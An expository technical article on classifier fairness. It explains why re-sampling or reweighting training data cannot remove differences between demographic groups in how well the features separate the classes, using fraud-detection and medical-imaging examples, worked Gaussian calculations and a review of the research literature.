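# Why re-sampling cannot remove differences in class separability between demographic groups, and what models must learn instead

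## How two groups can differ in a dataset

A binary classifier sorts cases into two classes, such as fraudulent and genuine applications for a bank account, or chest X-rays with and without signs of a disease. It learns from past cases whose class is known. A classifier with good overall accuracy can still make many more mistakes on one demographic group than on another. A common response is to re-sample the training data by dropping, repeating or weighting cases until the groups are equally large or have the same share of positives. This corrects some differences between groups, but it does not help when the recorded information separates the two classes less well in one group, because changing how often a case appears or how much weight it gets does not change the information recorded about it.

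The label Y is the outcome to predict, 1 for a positive case and 0 for a negative one. A positive case is whatever the classifier is meant to detect, such as a fraudulent application. The features X are the measurements available for the prediction, and the protected attribute A is the characteristic that defines the groups, such as age band or sex. A cell is one combination of group and label, such as fraudulent applications from people over 50.

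### Error rates and fairness criteria

Most classifiers compute a score for each case and flag every case that scores above a threshold. They can flag a negative case, which is a false positive, or miss a positive one, which is a false negative. *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* (Pombal, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) describes these errors in account-opening fraud, where a false positive is a genuine customer whom the bank turns away and a false negative is a fraudster who gets an account and leaves the bank with the loss. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of negatives that the classifier flags. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of positives that it misses, and the true positive rate (TPR) is 1 minus the FNR.

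Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications from people who give their age as over 50 and another 1,000 from people who give it as 50 or under, with 100 frauds in each thousand. The counts are invented:

| Stated age | Fraud, flagged | Fraud, missed | Genuine, flagged | Genuine, cleared | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50 | 80 | 20 | 27 | 873 | 80% | 3% |
| 50 or under | 60 | 40 | 63 | 837 | 60% | 7% |

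Across both groups the bank wrongly flags 90 of 1,800 genuine applicants, or 5%. This rate is realistic. *Turning the Tables* (Jesus, Pombal and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the Bank Account Fraud datasets, fixes the threshold at an overall FPR of 5%, because wrongly refused customers may take their business elsewhere, and then measures how much fraud the classifier catches. The overall rate hides large differences between the groups. Genuine applicants aged 50 or under are more than twice as likely to be refused as older ones, and the bank misses fraud in their group twice as often.

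Fairness criteria turn such comparisons into rules. Demographic parity requires equal shares of positive predictions, and the bank comes fairly close, flagging 10.7% of the older applicants and 12.3% of the younger ones. Equal opportunity requires equal TPR, which the bank misses by 20 percentage points. Equalised odds requires both equal TPR and equal FPR, so the bank fails that too. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed the last two criteria partly because demographic parity can rule out a perfect classifier. If one group has a higher share of positives, a classifier that flags exactly the positives will flag a higher share of that group.

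The most important criterion depends on what counts as a positive. In the lending example that Hardt and colleagues use, positives are people who would repay, so equal TPR protects deserving borrowers. In fraud detection, the negatives need protection, so Jesus and colleagues compare FPRs by dividing the lower by the higher. For the bank above, that ratio would be 3/7, or about 0.43. Other researchers report differences instead of ratios. *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* (Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) averages the TPR gap and the FPR gap (12 points in the table). *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (Ma, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) uses only the TPR gap and always measures it on the true population, whatever mixture of cases the classifier trained on. Measuring on the true population matters for any test of re-sampling, because a gap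 that closes on re-sampled data may remain among the people who actually apply.

All these figures describe a single threshold. Lowering it catches more fraud but also refuses more genuine customers, so TPR and FPR rise together. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR on the vertical axis against FPR on the horizontal axis for every possible threshold. A score no better than a coin toss produces the diagonal, and a better score produces a curve that bends further towards the top left corner. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises this in one number, which is 0.5 for a coin toss and 1 for perfect ranking.

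Drawing one ROC curve per group shows whether a gap comes from the choice of threshold or from the score. Hardt and colleagues drew these curves for 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and found that the curve for white borrowers lay above those for the minority groups. They stress that a lower curve means the score predicts default less well for that group, and does not indicate how often the group defaults.

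### Size, prevalence and class-conditional distribution

Probability theory splits any dataset of this kind into three factors:

P(X, Y, A) = P(A) × P(Y | A) × P(X | Y, A)

Groups can differ in each factor separately. The first factor is size, and N groups differ in size when P(A = a) ≠ 1/N for some group a. In the base version of the Bank Account Fraud data, 23% of applicants are over 50 and 77% are not.

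Prevalence is the share of positives in a group, and it differs when P(Y | A) ≠ P(Y). In the same data the fraud rate is 1.8% among the older applicants and 0.9% among the younger ones. Jesus and colleagues suggest a reason: banks give older customers larger lines of credit, so fraudsters gain more by posing as one. Prevalence puts direct pressure on error rates through an identity that Pombal and colleagues take from the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova. Writing p for a group's prevalence and PPV for precision, the share of flagged cases that really are positive,

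FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If a classifier has the same precision and TPR in both age groups, the older group's FPR must be about twice as high, because its odds of fraud are about twice as high.

Group size and prevalence determine the share of the data in each cell. Out of a million applications in the base dataset, about 6,900 are frauds with a younger stated age and 4,100 are frauds with an older one. Ma and colleagues write the population as a mixture of the four cells, weighted by these shares.

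The remaining factor is the class-conditional distribution, which describes the features of cases within each combination of group and label. It differs between groups when P(X | Y, A) ≠ P(X | Y). Pombal and colleagues illustrate this with a feature that rates how likely an applicant's e-mail address is to be fake. Fraudsters who pose as older people tend to sign up with fake addresses, so a suspicious address is a better sign of fraud among reportedly older applicants. This would be true even if fraud were equally common at every age. A plot of the pooled data may hide such a difference. In the plots Pombal and colleagues present, fraudulent and genuine cases form distinct clusters in one group and overlap in the other, and the combined plot shows neither pattern.

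Similar differences appear in medical data under other names. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) describes a "presentation disparity" in chest X-rays, where doctors diagnose one group later in the course of a disease, so the disease looks more severe in that group's images. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, give the example of hospitals whose referral policies send patients for ultrasound at different stages of illness. Some such differences are biological. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) concludes that a disease is not guaranteed to be equally predictable in every group, so an error gap alone is weak evidence of a faulty algorithm.

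If a model is group-blind, meaning it does not receive the protected attribute, only this third factor can make its error rates differ between groups. The model applies the same rule to everybody, so its TPR in a group depends only on how the features of that group's positives are distributed, and its FPR only on the features of the negatives. If those distributions match across groups, the error rates match too, however unequal the groups are in size or prevalence. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, reach the same result for what they call label shift, a difference in prevalence alone, whether the model is good or bad. They call the opposite case, equal prevalence with different P(X | Y), presentation shift. In that case, even the best possible model can have different error rates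 across groups. The invented bank is an example of presentation shift if its classifier is group-blind. Both groups have 1,000 applicants and 100 frauds, so there is nothing left to balance, and the gap has to come from the features.

All of this assumes that the recorded labels are correct. If annotators mislabel one group more often than another, the error rates become unreliable, which is a separate problem.

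### Competing definitions of separability disparity

The name "separability disparity" comes from Jesus and colleagues, who define it as

P(X, Y) ≠ P(X, Y | A)

The definition covers more than its name suggests. By the product rule, P(X, Y | A) equals P(Y | A) × P(X | Y, A), so a difference between groups in either factor satisfies it. The base dataset's fraud rates of 0.9% and 1.8% would satisfy it even if frauds looked the same in both age groups.

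Their example is similarly imprecise because it mixes a difference in prevalence with a difference in how well a feature helps to identify fraud. They suppose that people aged 20 to 40 more often use cash machines in dark places, where criminals are more likely to clone their cards. Knowing whether a machine has a light nearby then helps to identify fraud in that age group but not in the others. However, the group also has more fraud in this example.

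Pombal and colleagues, whose taxonomy Jesus and colleagues build on, had used that same formula for an umbrella category, "protected attribute bias", which takes in prevalence differences along with everything else. For the narrower phenomenon they wrote

P(X | Y) ≠ P(X | Y, A)

A prevalence gap cannot satisfy this condition, because the condition compares frauds only with frauds and genuine cases only with genuine cases. Variant III, the dataset that Jesus and colleagues later built, also fits the narrow version. It has two groups of equal size with 1.1% fraud in each, plus two artificial features that separate fraud from genuine applications better in one group. A reader who relies on the broad definition will count prevalence gaps as differences in separability, even though re-sampling can remove prevalence gaps.

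### Overlap and location

Even the narrow condition covers two situations that need different remedies. In the first, positives and negatives overlap more in one group than in the other. In fraud detection, for example, the group with more overlap has more genuine applicants whose features look like fraud and more frauds that look genuine. In the second, the classes overlap equally in both groups, but at different places on the feature scale. For example, a blood marker might run higher in one sex among both healthy and sick people, while the gap between healthy and sick is the same in both sexes.

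Per-group ROC curves distinguish these two kinds of difference. Hardt and colleagues call the curves identical when each threshold produces the same FPR and TPR in every group, and matching when the groups trace the same curve but reach a given point on it at different thresholds. A pure difference in location gives matching curves that are not identical. A single threshold then treats the groups unequally, while a separate threshold for each group puts them at the same point on the curve with no loss of accuracy in either. Setting separate thresholds requires using the protected attribute when making the decision.

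When the classes overlap more in one group, that group's whole ROC curve is lower. No choice of thresholds can raise it to the other group's curve, and a classifier that must satisfy equalised odds can do no better than the lower of the two curves at each false positive rate. Raising the lower curve requires features that carry more information about the people in that group.

A third definition in the literature isolates overlap. Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, measure separability within each group by the Chernoff information, a quantity from information theory that approximates how fast the error of the best possible classifier shrinks:

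C(P₀, P₁) = −min log Σ P₀(x)^(1−u) P₁(x)^u, with the minimum over u between 0 and 1

Here P₀ and P₁ are the feature distributions of the group's negatives and positives, and the sum runs over all feature values x. The result is zero when the two distributions coincide and grows as they become more separated. In the paper's example, negatives are normally distributed around 1 and positives around 4, both with standard deviation 1, which gives 9/8. Adding 10 to every value does not change the result, but doubling both standard deviations reduces it to 9/32. Chernoff information describes what a classifier built for one group could achieve, so two groups with equal Chernoff information can still get unequal error rates from a group-blind model if one group's feature values are shifted relative to the other's.

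Class separability here means how little the features of positives and negatives overlap within a group. A separability disparity is a difference in that overlap between groups, with more overlap in the group that is harder to classify.

### "Subgroup separability" in medical imaging

Papers on medical imaging use a similar phrase, "subgroup separability", for something else. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, define it as how easily a model can identify the group a person belongs to. "Group predictability" is a clearer name. They measured it by training classifiers to predict the group from the image, and the AUC ranged from 0.642 for sex in photographs of the retina to 0.986 for sex in chest X-rays. Neither number measures whether disease is easier to detect in men or in women. *Exploring the interplay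 of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025), a study of mammograms, and *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) use the phrase in the same way. So do Pfohl and colleagues, who also use "separation" for the fairness criterion that scores be independent of the group once the label is known.

Group predictability does affect what a group-blind model can do. Jones and Glocker write the model's target as a weighted average over groups:

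P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, A = a) × P(A = a | X)

When the features clearly indicate the group, one weight is close to 1 and the others close to 0, so the model can learn a separate rule for each group without receiving the protected attribute. If the features contain no information about the group, the model applies the same blend of the groups' rules to everyone.

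## Why re-sampling leaves the overlap between classes unchanged

Write p(a, y) for the share of all cases that belong to group a and have label y. With two groups and two labels, the features in the population follow a mixture of four cells:

P(X) = Σ p(a, y) × P(X | Y = y, A = a)

Re-sampling multiplies the frequency of every case in a cell by the same factor, w(a, y). With a factor of 2, each case appears twice or counts double in training. With a factor of 0.5, a random half of the cases drops out, or each case counts half. Afterwards, each cell's share is proportional to w(a, y) × p(a, y).

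The distribution of features inside a cell is the frequency of each feature value x divided by the total frequency of the cell. Re-sampling multiplies both by w(a, y), so the factor cancels:

[w(a, y) × P(x, y, a)] / [w(a, y) × P(y, a)] = P(x | y, a)

Whatever the four factors are, re-sampling leaves every class-conditional distribution unchanged, apart from chance variation in which cases drop out, so the positives and negatives of a group overlap as much as they did before.

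### Error rates under a fixed rule

When the classification rule is fixed, a group's TPR and FPR depend only on its class-conditional distributions, so re-sampling cannot change them. In the invented bank data, the classifier flags 60 of the 100 frauds with a stated age of 50 or under. If the bank repeats each of those frauds ten times, the same classifier flags 600 out of 1,000, and the TPR is still 60%. The TPR across both groups does change, from 70% to 62%, because most of the frauds now come from the group with the lower rate.

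The same reasoning applies at every threshold, so each group's ROC curve for a given score does not change. Ma and colleagues note that giving the four cells equal weight in a validation set changes the measured overall error but not the TPR gap.

Re-sampling can therefore affect a group's error rates only by changing which rule the model learns. It can do so because it alters distributions that pool several cells. After re-sampling, group a has a different mix of positives and negatives, so the overall distribution of its features changes, as does P(Y | X), the probability of a positive given the features. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) show in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* that these changes can be unwelcome. In one type of task they analyse, the useful part of the features is unrelated to the group in the original data but becomes related to it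 after balancing.

The cancellation requires that all cases in a cell have the same chance of selection. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) states this condition explicitly for changing the number of negatives in a training set, and warns that choosing cases non-randomly can introduce bias. Some methods break the condition on purpose. Preferential sampling, for example, ranks cases by how likely they are to be positive, then duplicates or removes those nearest the boundary between the classes. Removing borderline negatives makes the classes look better separated in the training data, but the model must still classify borderline people when it is in use.

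### The Kamiran and Calders weights

Preferential sampling comes from Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, who also proposed a widely used set of weights that does treat all cases in a cell alike. They call the method reweighing. Each case receives the weight

W(A, Y) = P(A) × P(Y) / P(A, Y)

The numerator is the share of the data the cell would have if group and label were independent, and the denominator is its actual share. Cells that are rarer than they would be under independence get a weight above 1, and cells that are more common get a weight below 1.

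Their worked example has ten job applicants, five men and five women. Four of the men and two of the women were accepted. Half the applicants are women and 60% of all applicants were accepted, so under independence accepted women would make up 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the data. They make up 20%, which gives a weight of 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. The other weights follow in the same way:

| Cell | Cases | Weight | Weighted cases |
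|---|---|---|---|
| Women, accepted | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Women, rejected | 3 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Men, accepted | 4 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Men, rejected | 1 | 2 | 2 |

In the weighted data, three out of five applicants of each sex are accepted. For learning methods that cannot use weights, Kamiran and Calders draw cases at random from each cell, with replacement, until the sample reaches the cell's weighted size. Schrouff and colleagues treat dropping, repeating and weighting cases as versions of one operation, which multiplies the original distribution by this ratio.

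When group and label are independent, P(A, Y) equals P(A) × P(Y), and every weight is 1. The weighted data are then identical to the original data, so training on them produces the same model. The weight formula does not include x, so even a large difference in class separability does not affect the weights.

In the base dataset of the Bank Account Fraud data, fraud is twice as common among older applicants, so the weights are about 0.62 for fraudulent applications with an older stated age and 1.23 for those with a younger one. The weights for genuine applications stay within 1% of 1. In Variant III, group sizes and fraud rates are equal, so all four weights are 1, even though the variant was built to make fraud easier to separate from genuine applications in one group than in the other.

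Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, tested the method in simulations that included control conditions where both groups had 10% prevalence and the same class-conditional distributions. Over 3,000 repetitions, the weights changed each group's FNR by at most 0.1 percentage points. Since there was no gap between the groups to close, this result confirms only that the weights have almost no effect when prevalence is equal.

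Other weighting schemes can still have an effect here. For example, giving positives half the total weight in each group would make each fraud in Variant III count about 90 times as much as a genuine application. A worked example shows what such a change can achieve.

### Two groups with different overlap

In this example, a single feature x follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 in every combination of group and class. In the harder group, the negatives have mean −0.5 and the positives +0.5. In the easier group, the means are −1.5 and +1.5. The groups are the same size and half of each is positive, so the Kamiran and Calders weights are all 1.

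A rule that flags every case with x above a threshold t has these error rates, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z:

| | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|
| Harder group | 1 − Φ(t + 0.5) | Φ(t − 0.5) |
| Easier group | 1 − Φ(t + 1.5) | Φ(t − 1.5) |

The best shared threshold is 0, halfway between the two class means in each group. It gives an FPR and an FNR of 30.9% in the harder group and 6.7% in the easier one, and an average error of 18.8%. Because 0 is also the best threshold for each group separately, a model given each person's group could not reduce these errors. They are the Bayes error, the lowest error that any rule can reach with this feature. Maloof (2003) points out in *Learning When Data Sets are Imbalanced and When Costs are Unequal* that the overlap between the two class distributions produces this error.

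Now give the four cells any positive weights. A group-blind model that minimises the weighted error flags a value x when the weighted density of positives at x exceeds that of negatives. The normal density with mean m and standard deviation 1 equals the standard normal density multiplied by e^(mx − m²/2). The standard normal density appears in all four cells and cancels, so the ratio of positives to negatives is

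R(x) = [a·e^(x/2) + b·e^(3x/2)] / [c·e^(−x/2) + d·e^(−3x/2)]

The constants a and c contain the weights of the harder group's positives and negatives, and b and d contain those of the easier group. All four are greater than zero. As x increases, both terms in the numerator grow and both terms in the denominator shrink, so R(x) rises steadily from 0 towards infinity and passes 1 exactly once. The best rule is therefore a single threshold, whatever the weights.

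No finite threshold gives the groups equal error rates. Because Φ is strictly increasing, 1 − Φ(t + 0.5) is larger than 1 − Φ(t + 1.5) and Φ(t − 0.5) is larger than Φ(t − 1.5) for every t, so the harder group always has both the higher FPR and the higher FNR. The gaps vanish only in the limits where the rule flags everybody or nobody.

Changing the group sizes does not even move the threshold. If each group keeps equal weights for its positives and negatives, then a = c and b = d, so R(0) = 1 and the threshold stays at 0, even with ten copies of everyone in the harder group. Changing the balance between positives and negatives does move it. Counting each positive 4.8 times lowers the threshold to −1, and counting each negative 4.8 times raises it to 1:

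| Threshold | FPR, harder group | FPR, easier group | FPR ratio | FNR, harder group | FNR, easier group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 69.1% | 30.9% | 2.2 | 6.7% | 0.6% |
| 0 | 30.9% | 6.7% | 4.6 | 30.9% | 6.7% |
| 1 | 6.7% | 0.6% | 10.8 | 69.1% | 30.9% |

Moving the threshold to −1 or 1 raises the average error from 18.8% to 26.8%. Whether this appears to help fairness depends on the measure. As the threshold rises from −1 to 1, the FPR ratio grows from 2.2 to 10.8, while the difference in FPR shrinks from 38 percentage points to 6. In every row, the AUC is 0.76 for the harder group and 0.98 for the easier one.

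### Re-sampling as a change of threshold

The link between class balance and threshold is an old result in cost-sensitive learning, the study of problems in which some mistakes cost more than others. A standard classifier flags a case when it estimates the probability of a positive to be at least 50%. To obtain the decisions that belong to a different probability threshold p*, Elkan proved, one can multiply the number of negatives by

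p* / (1 − p*)

In the Gaussian example, the probability of a positive at x = −1 is about 17%. Moving the threshold there requires multiplying the number of negatives by 0.17/0.83, or about 0.21, which is equivalent to counting each positive 4.8 times. Elkan advised training on the data as they are and setting the threshold afterwards. He argued that changing the class balance has little effect on what standard Bayesian and decision tree methods learn. A Bayesian classifier, for example, describes each class separately, so re-sampling changes only its estimate of how common each class is.

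Maloof tested the equivalence of re-sampling and varying the threshold on a program that detects rooftops in aerial images. The data contained 781 rooftops and 17,048 other shapes. He trained one series of classifiers with fewer and fewer non-rooftops, and another with more and more copies of the rooftops. He also trained a classifier on the original data and varied its threshold. With naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, the three procedures produced almost identical ROC curves. With the decision tree program C5.0, the curves were similar but not as close together. The two kinds of sampling led to different points on the curve, but neither produced a noticeably better curve.

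These results concern two classes without demographic groups. When a group-blind model is trained on four cells, one for each combination of class and group, re-sampling can change the order in which it ranks cases if there are several features, though not if there is a single feature whose likelihood ratio always rises, as in the Gaussian example. Suppose a suspicious e-mail address is the best sign of fraud among older applicants and an unusual device is the best sign among younger ones. Giving more weight to the younger applicants makes the model rely more on the device, which can raise their ROC curve and lower that of the older applicants. However, each group has a best possible curve, obtained by ranking its members by the ratio P(x | Y = 1, A) / P(x | Y = 0, A). Re-sampling does not change that ratio, so no choice of weights can lift a group above its best curve.

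### A balanced metric with unequal errors

Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies (2021), in *FairBalance*, make a stronger case for re-sampling. They argue that equalised odds is out of reach under ordinary training unless every group has the same weighted ratio of positives to negatives. Their proof uses a property of logistic regression, a model that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. At the best fit, the weighted prediction errors add up to zero, and under their assumptions they do so within each group. Writing c₁ and c₀ for the average predicted probability among a group's positives and negatives, this means

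(weighted positives) × (1 − c₁) = (weighted negatives) × c₀

If c₁ and c₀ are the same in all groups, the ratio of weighted positives to weighted negatives must be the same too. But the ratio can also be the same when c₁ and c₀ differ between groups, for example when one group has a high c₁ and a low c₀ and another has moderate values of both.

Their method, FairBalance, sets the ratio to 1:1 in every group. The equation then reduces to c₁ + c₀ = 1, so the sum of the two averages is the same everywhere. This guarantees a value of zero for a smoothed version of a common fairness metric, the average odds difference:

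½ × [(FPR of group 1 − FPR of group 2) + (TPR of group 1 − TPR of group 2)]

The average odds difference averages the signed differences in FPR and TPR, so they can cancel. At threshold 0 in the Gaussian example, the harder group's FPR is 24.2 points higher than the easier group's and its TPR is 24.2 points lower. The average is exactly zero, even though both of the harder group's error rates are more than four times the easier group's. Averaging the absolute differences, as Schweighofer and colleagues do, would give 24.2 points.

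Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee falls short of equalised odds, as their experiments also show. They trained logistic regression with FairBalance on eight datasets, and the smoothed average odds difference on the training data was at most 0.02 in each. On records of credit card defaults it was 0.00, yet the largest TPR gap between groups was 17 points. The method did reduce large gaps on some other datasets. In test data on criminal reoffending, for example, the TPR gap fell from 23 points to 7. Prevalence varies between groups in those data, so the improvement is consistent with the derivation, in which re-sampling can remove the part of a gap that comes from prevalence.

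### Models that receive the group as an input

A group-aware model can learn a separate rule for each group, which gives the cell weights more influence. For group a, the logarithm of the odds that a case is positive is

log [w(a, 1) p(a, 1) / (w(a, 0) p(a, 0))] + log [P(x | Y = 1, A = a) / P(x | Y = 0, A = a)]

Re-sampling changes only the first term, the group's prior log-odds, which is the same for everyone in the group. Adding a constant to everyone's log-odds has the same effect as moving that group's threshold, so weighting the four combinations of class and group is equivalent to setting a separate threshold for each group.

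Ionescu and colleagues calculate that the Kamiran and Calders weights shift each group's log-odds by the log-odds of the overall prevalence minus the log-odds of the group's own prevalence, so the shift is zero when the two prevalences are equal. In their simulations, a minority group with 13.5% prevalence alongside a majority with 10% received a shift of −0.26, and its false negative rate under logistic regression rose from 30.7% to 36.8%.

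Other weights can equalise one error rate between the groups. In the harder group of the Gaussian example, the second term above is x, so weighting that group's negatives by e (about 2.7) moves its threshold from 0 to 1. Its FPR falls to 6.7%, the same as in the easier group, but its FNR rises to 69.1%. Weighting its positives by e instead equalises the FNR at 6.7% but raises its FPR to 69.1%.

No pair of thresholds equalises both the false positive rate and the false negative rate across the two groups. Equal false positive rates require the harder group's threshold to be 1 higher than the easier group's, while equal false negative rates require it to be 1 lower. Equalising both rates therefore means making decisions in the easier group less accurate than its features allow.

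Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) give the general version of this result in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*. For criteria such as equal TPR or equal FPR, the most accurate rule that meets the criterion applies a separate threshold to each group, and training an ordinary classifier on data with suitably adjusted cell shares can produce this rule. Re-sampling can therefore be an effective way to enforce a chosen criterion, which it does by trading false positives against false negatives along each group's existing ROC curve.

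A group-blind model falls somewhere in between if its features partly reveal the group. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) derives optimal fair rules in which the threshold for each person depends on the probability that they belong to each group. If the features identify the group almost perfectly, as chest X-rays do for sex, this is close to having a separate threshold for each group.

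### Limited data and restricted models

The argument so far applies to a learner that finds the best rule for the weighted population. Real models learn from finite samples and can often represent only certain kinds of rule, such as a weighted sum of the features. Both restrictions add errors beyond the Bayes error, and re-sampling can change each group's share of those extra errors.

A restricted model has to compromise when no rule it can represent suits everyone, and cases with more weight influence the compromise more. In a finite sample, a rule fitted mostly to the larger group may also miss patterns in the smaller one. In these situations, over-sampling the harder group can reduce the errors that its features don't make unavoidable. It can also make results worse, because a large weight on a few cases magnifies their random quirks. Schrouff and colleagues mention that weighting can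 give more variable results than dropping cases and may work poorly in models with very many parameters.

More data reduces sampling error but does not remove the difference in class overlap between groups. Ma and colleagues prove that when all four class-group cells are equally large, the trained model's TPR gap approaches the ideal balanced model's gap as the data grows, and this gap can be well above zero.

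### Copies and synthetic cases

Maloof calculated that he would have had to duplicate each rooftop about 196 times to make rooftops 90% of the training data. That would have produced more than 153,000 positive examples of the same 781 rooftops. If a rooftop looks like a car park in the original data, it looks like a car park in every copy. For a method that minimises the sum of its errors, 196 copies of a case are equivalent to one case with a weight of 196.

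Accurate synthetic data also leave the overlap between classes unchanged. A generator learns the distribution of features in a cell from real cases and then draws artificial cases from it. If the generator is accurate, the artificial positives in the harder group overlap with the negatives just as the real ones do. Ma and colleagues point out that, for a whole population, adding perfect synthetic data is the same as changing the weights of the cells.

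In small samples, synthetic data and weighting can have different effects, since new combinations of features may fill sparse regions of the data and make the fitted rule less erratic. In simulations with 15 features and logistic regression, Ma and colleagues found that synthetic data generally reduced the TPR gap more than weighting did. They also note that a generator trained beforehand on other data can add outside information, such as what a rare disease looks like. This information can help a model find a better rule for the features it has, but it does not add new measurements to anyone's record.

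An inaccurate generator can make the training data look fairer than the population. Suppose one replaced the harder group's real cases with synthetic cases that had means of −1.5 and +1.5. The two groups would then be identical in training, and a model tested on similar synthetic data would have an error rate of 6.7% in both. It would still learn a threshold of 0, and its error rate for real people in the harder group would still be 30.9%. If the model used the average of two independent, equally accurate readings of x for each of those people, that rate would fall to 24.0%, but using a copy of the first reading as the second would leave it unchanged.

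## What balancing repairs and where it fails

Unequal cell sizes can widen a gap between groups by influencing which rule a model learns. Balancing can remove this extra part of the gap. Ma and colleagues calculate how the extra part arises in a group-blind model that has found the best rule for its training data. They measure the gap as the difference in true positive rate (TPR) between groups.

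### How imbalance moves the decision boundary

Suppose positives are rarer in group B than in group A. The odds ratio, OR, is the odds of a positive in A divided by the odds in B. Counting each of B's positives OR times gives the two groups equal prevalence. If B supplies a share s(x) of the positives with features x, this extra weight multiplies the odds that such a case is positive by

1 + (OR − 1) × s(x)

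In the base version of the Bank Account Fraud data, group B would be the applicants with a younger stated age, and OR is about 2. If all the frauds with features similar to an applicant's come from that group, the applicant's odds of fraud double. If half of them do, the odds rise by half, and if none do, the odds stay the same. Because the odds never fall, the model still flags everyone it flagged before, and some new cases.

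The TPR gap narrows only if the newly flagged positives come disproportionately from B. Ma and colleagues therefore assume that, just below the old boundary, B's share of the positives exceeds its overall share s_B by at least κ. If A's TPR also stays at least as high as B's, balancing prevalence narrows the gap by at least

κ × c / (s_A × s_B) × log[1 + (OR − 1) × (s_B + κ)]

Here s_A is A's overall share of the positives, and c is a lower limit on how densely positives lie just below the boundary. If both groups' positives had the same feature distribution, B's share would be the same everywhere and κ would be zero, because a group-blind model would have no TPR gap to close.

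Group size has a separate effect. Let w be B's share of the data, and keep the distribution within each group fixed. As w grows, the log-odds of a positive at x change at the rate

g_A(x) × g_B(x) × [η_B(x) − η_A(x)] / [q₀(x) × q₁(x)]

In this formula, g_A and g_B are the densities of the features in each group, η_A and η_B are the probabilities of a positive given x in each group, and q₀ and q₁ are the densities of negatives and positives in the pooled data. Only the square bracket in the numerator can be negative, so increasing B's share raises the odds exactly where a member of B is more likely to be positive than a member of A with the same features. In the Gaussian example, both groups have a 50% probability of a positive at the boundary, so changing the group sizes left the threshold at 0.

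If B's members are more likely than A's to be positive throughout the zone just below the boundary, and B's positives are again over-represented in that zone, the TPR gap grows at least in proportion to how far A's share of the data exceeds one half.

### The gap that full balancing leaves

Full balancing raises every cell to the size of the largest one. In Ma and colleagues' main simulation, group A has 2,000 positives and 3,000 negatives, and group B has 1,000 positives and 3,000 negatives. Adding 1,000 positives to B equalises prevalence and, with these numbers, group size. Adding another 1,000 positives to each group brings all four cells to 3,000.

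Their theorem on full balancing sums the gains from equalising prevalence, group size and the two classes, then subtracts a penalty for inaccurate synthetic data. The guarantee requires conditions similar to the earlier ones, including that B's positives are over-represented throughout the zone the boundary crosses.

In the Gaussian example, suppose 17% of each group are positive. The best shared threshold is then 1, which gives a TPR of 31% in the harder group and 69% in the easier one. Fully balancing the classes moves the threshold to 0 and raises the TPRs to 69% and 93%. The TPR gap falls from 38 points to 24, but the FPR gap grows from 6 points to 24, and the average error in the real population rises from about 12% to 19%.

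The remaining 24 points are the TPR gap of the ideal balanced classifier, the best rule of its kind for a population with a quarter of its members in each cell. A classifier trained on fully balanced data approaches this gap because, as Ma and colleagues argue, a small error in the learned score changes decisions only for people whose scores are close to the threshold. As the data grow and the synthetic cases become more accurate, the error changes fewer decisions, so each group's TPR approaches its value under the ideal classifier. The difference between the two shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, and no method can improve on that rate in general.

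The limit is the difference between the shares of A's and B's positives that the ideal classifier flags, and nothing in the procedure pushes this difference towards zero.

### Searching for better cell sizes

Because equal cell sizes do not guarantee equal TPRs, Ma and colleagues propose Accuracy-Constrained Adaptive Synthetic Augmentation (ACASA), which searches for cell sizes that bring the TPRs closer together. It starts with no added cases and tries changing the number added to one cell at a time. In the main simulation, each step is 20% of the largest cell's size.

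For each option, the procedure trains a classifier on part of the data, then measures the TPR gap and the error on held-out real cases. It discards options that raise the error by more than one percentage point over the original model. It then picks the remaining option with the smallest gap, provided the gap improves by more than 0.3 points. If no single change qualifies, it tries nearby combinations of cell sizes, and it stops if those fail too.

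The simulation compared three ways of adding cases. One simply increased the weights of real cases. SMOTE creates artificial cases between a real case and one of its neighbours in the same cell, and ADASYN is a variant that adds more cases where the classes mix. These are averages over 200 runs with logistic regression, tested on 5,000 new cases per cell:

| Training data | TPR gap (points) | Accuracy | AUC |
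|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.0 | 61.9% | 0.77 |
| Fully balanced, weights | 23.6 | 73.5% | 0.79 |
| Fully balanced, SMOTE | 21.4 | 75.6% | 0.81 |
| Fully balanced, ADASYN | 20.6 | 75.8% | 0.82 |
| ACASA, weights | 16.7 | 73.1% | 0.81 |
| ACASA, SMOTE | 14.5 | 75.3% | 0.82 |
| ACASA, ADASYN | 15.3 | 75.2% | 0.82 |

Full balancing removed about a sixth to a quarter of the gap, and ACASA removed 40% to 48%. Even a search aimed directly at the TPR gap left a gap of more than 14 points. Balanced training has an advantage in the accuracy figures because the test set also has four equal cells. The study does not report the FPR gap, and Ma and colleagues leave equalised odds to future work, so some of the improvement may have been achieved by worsening false-positive rates, as in the Gaussian example.

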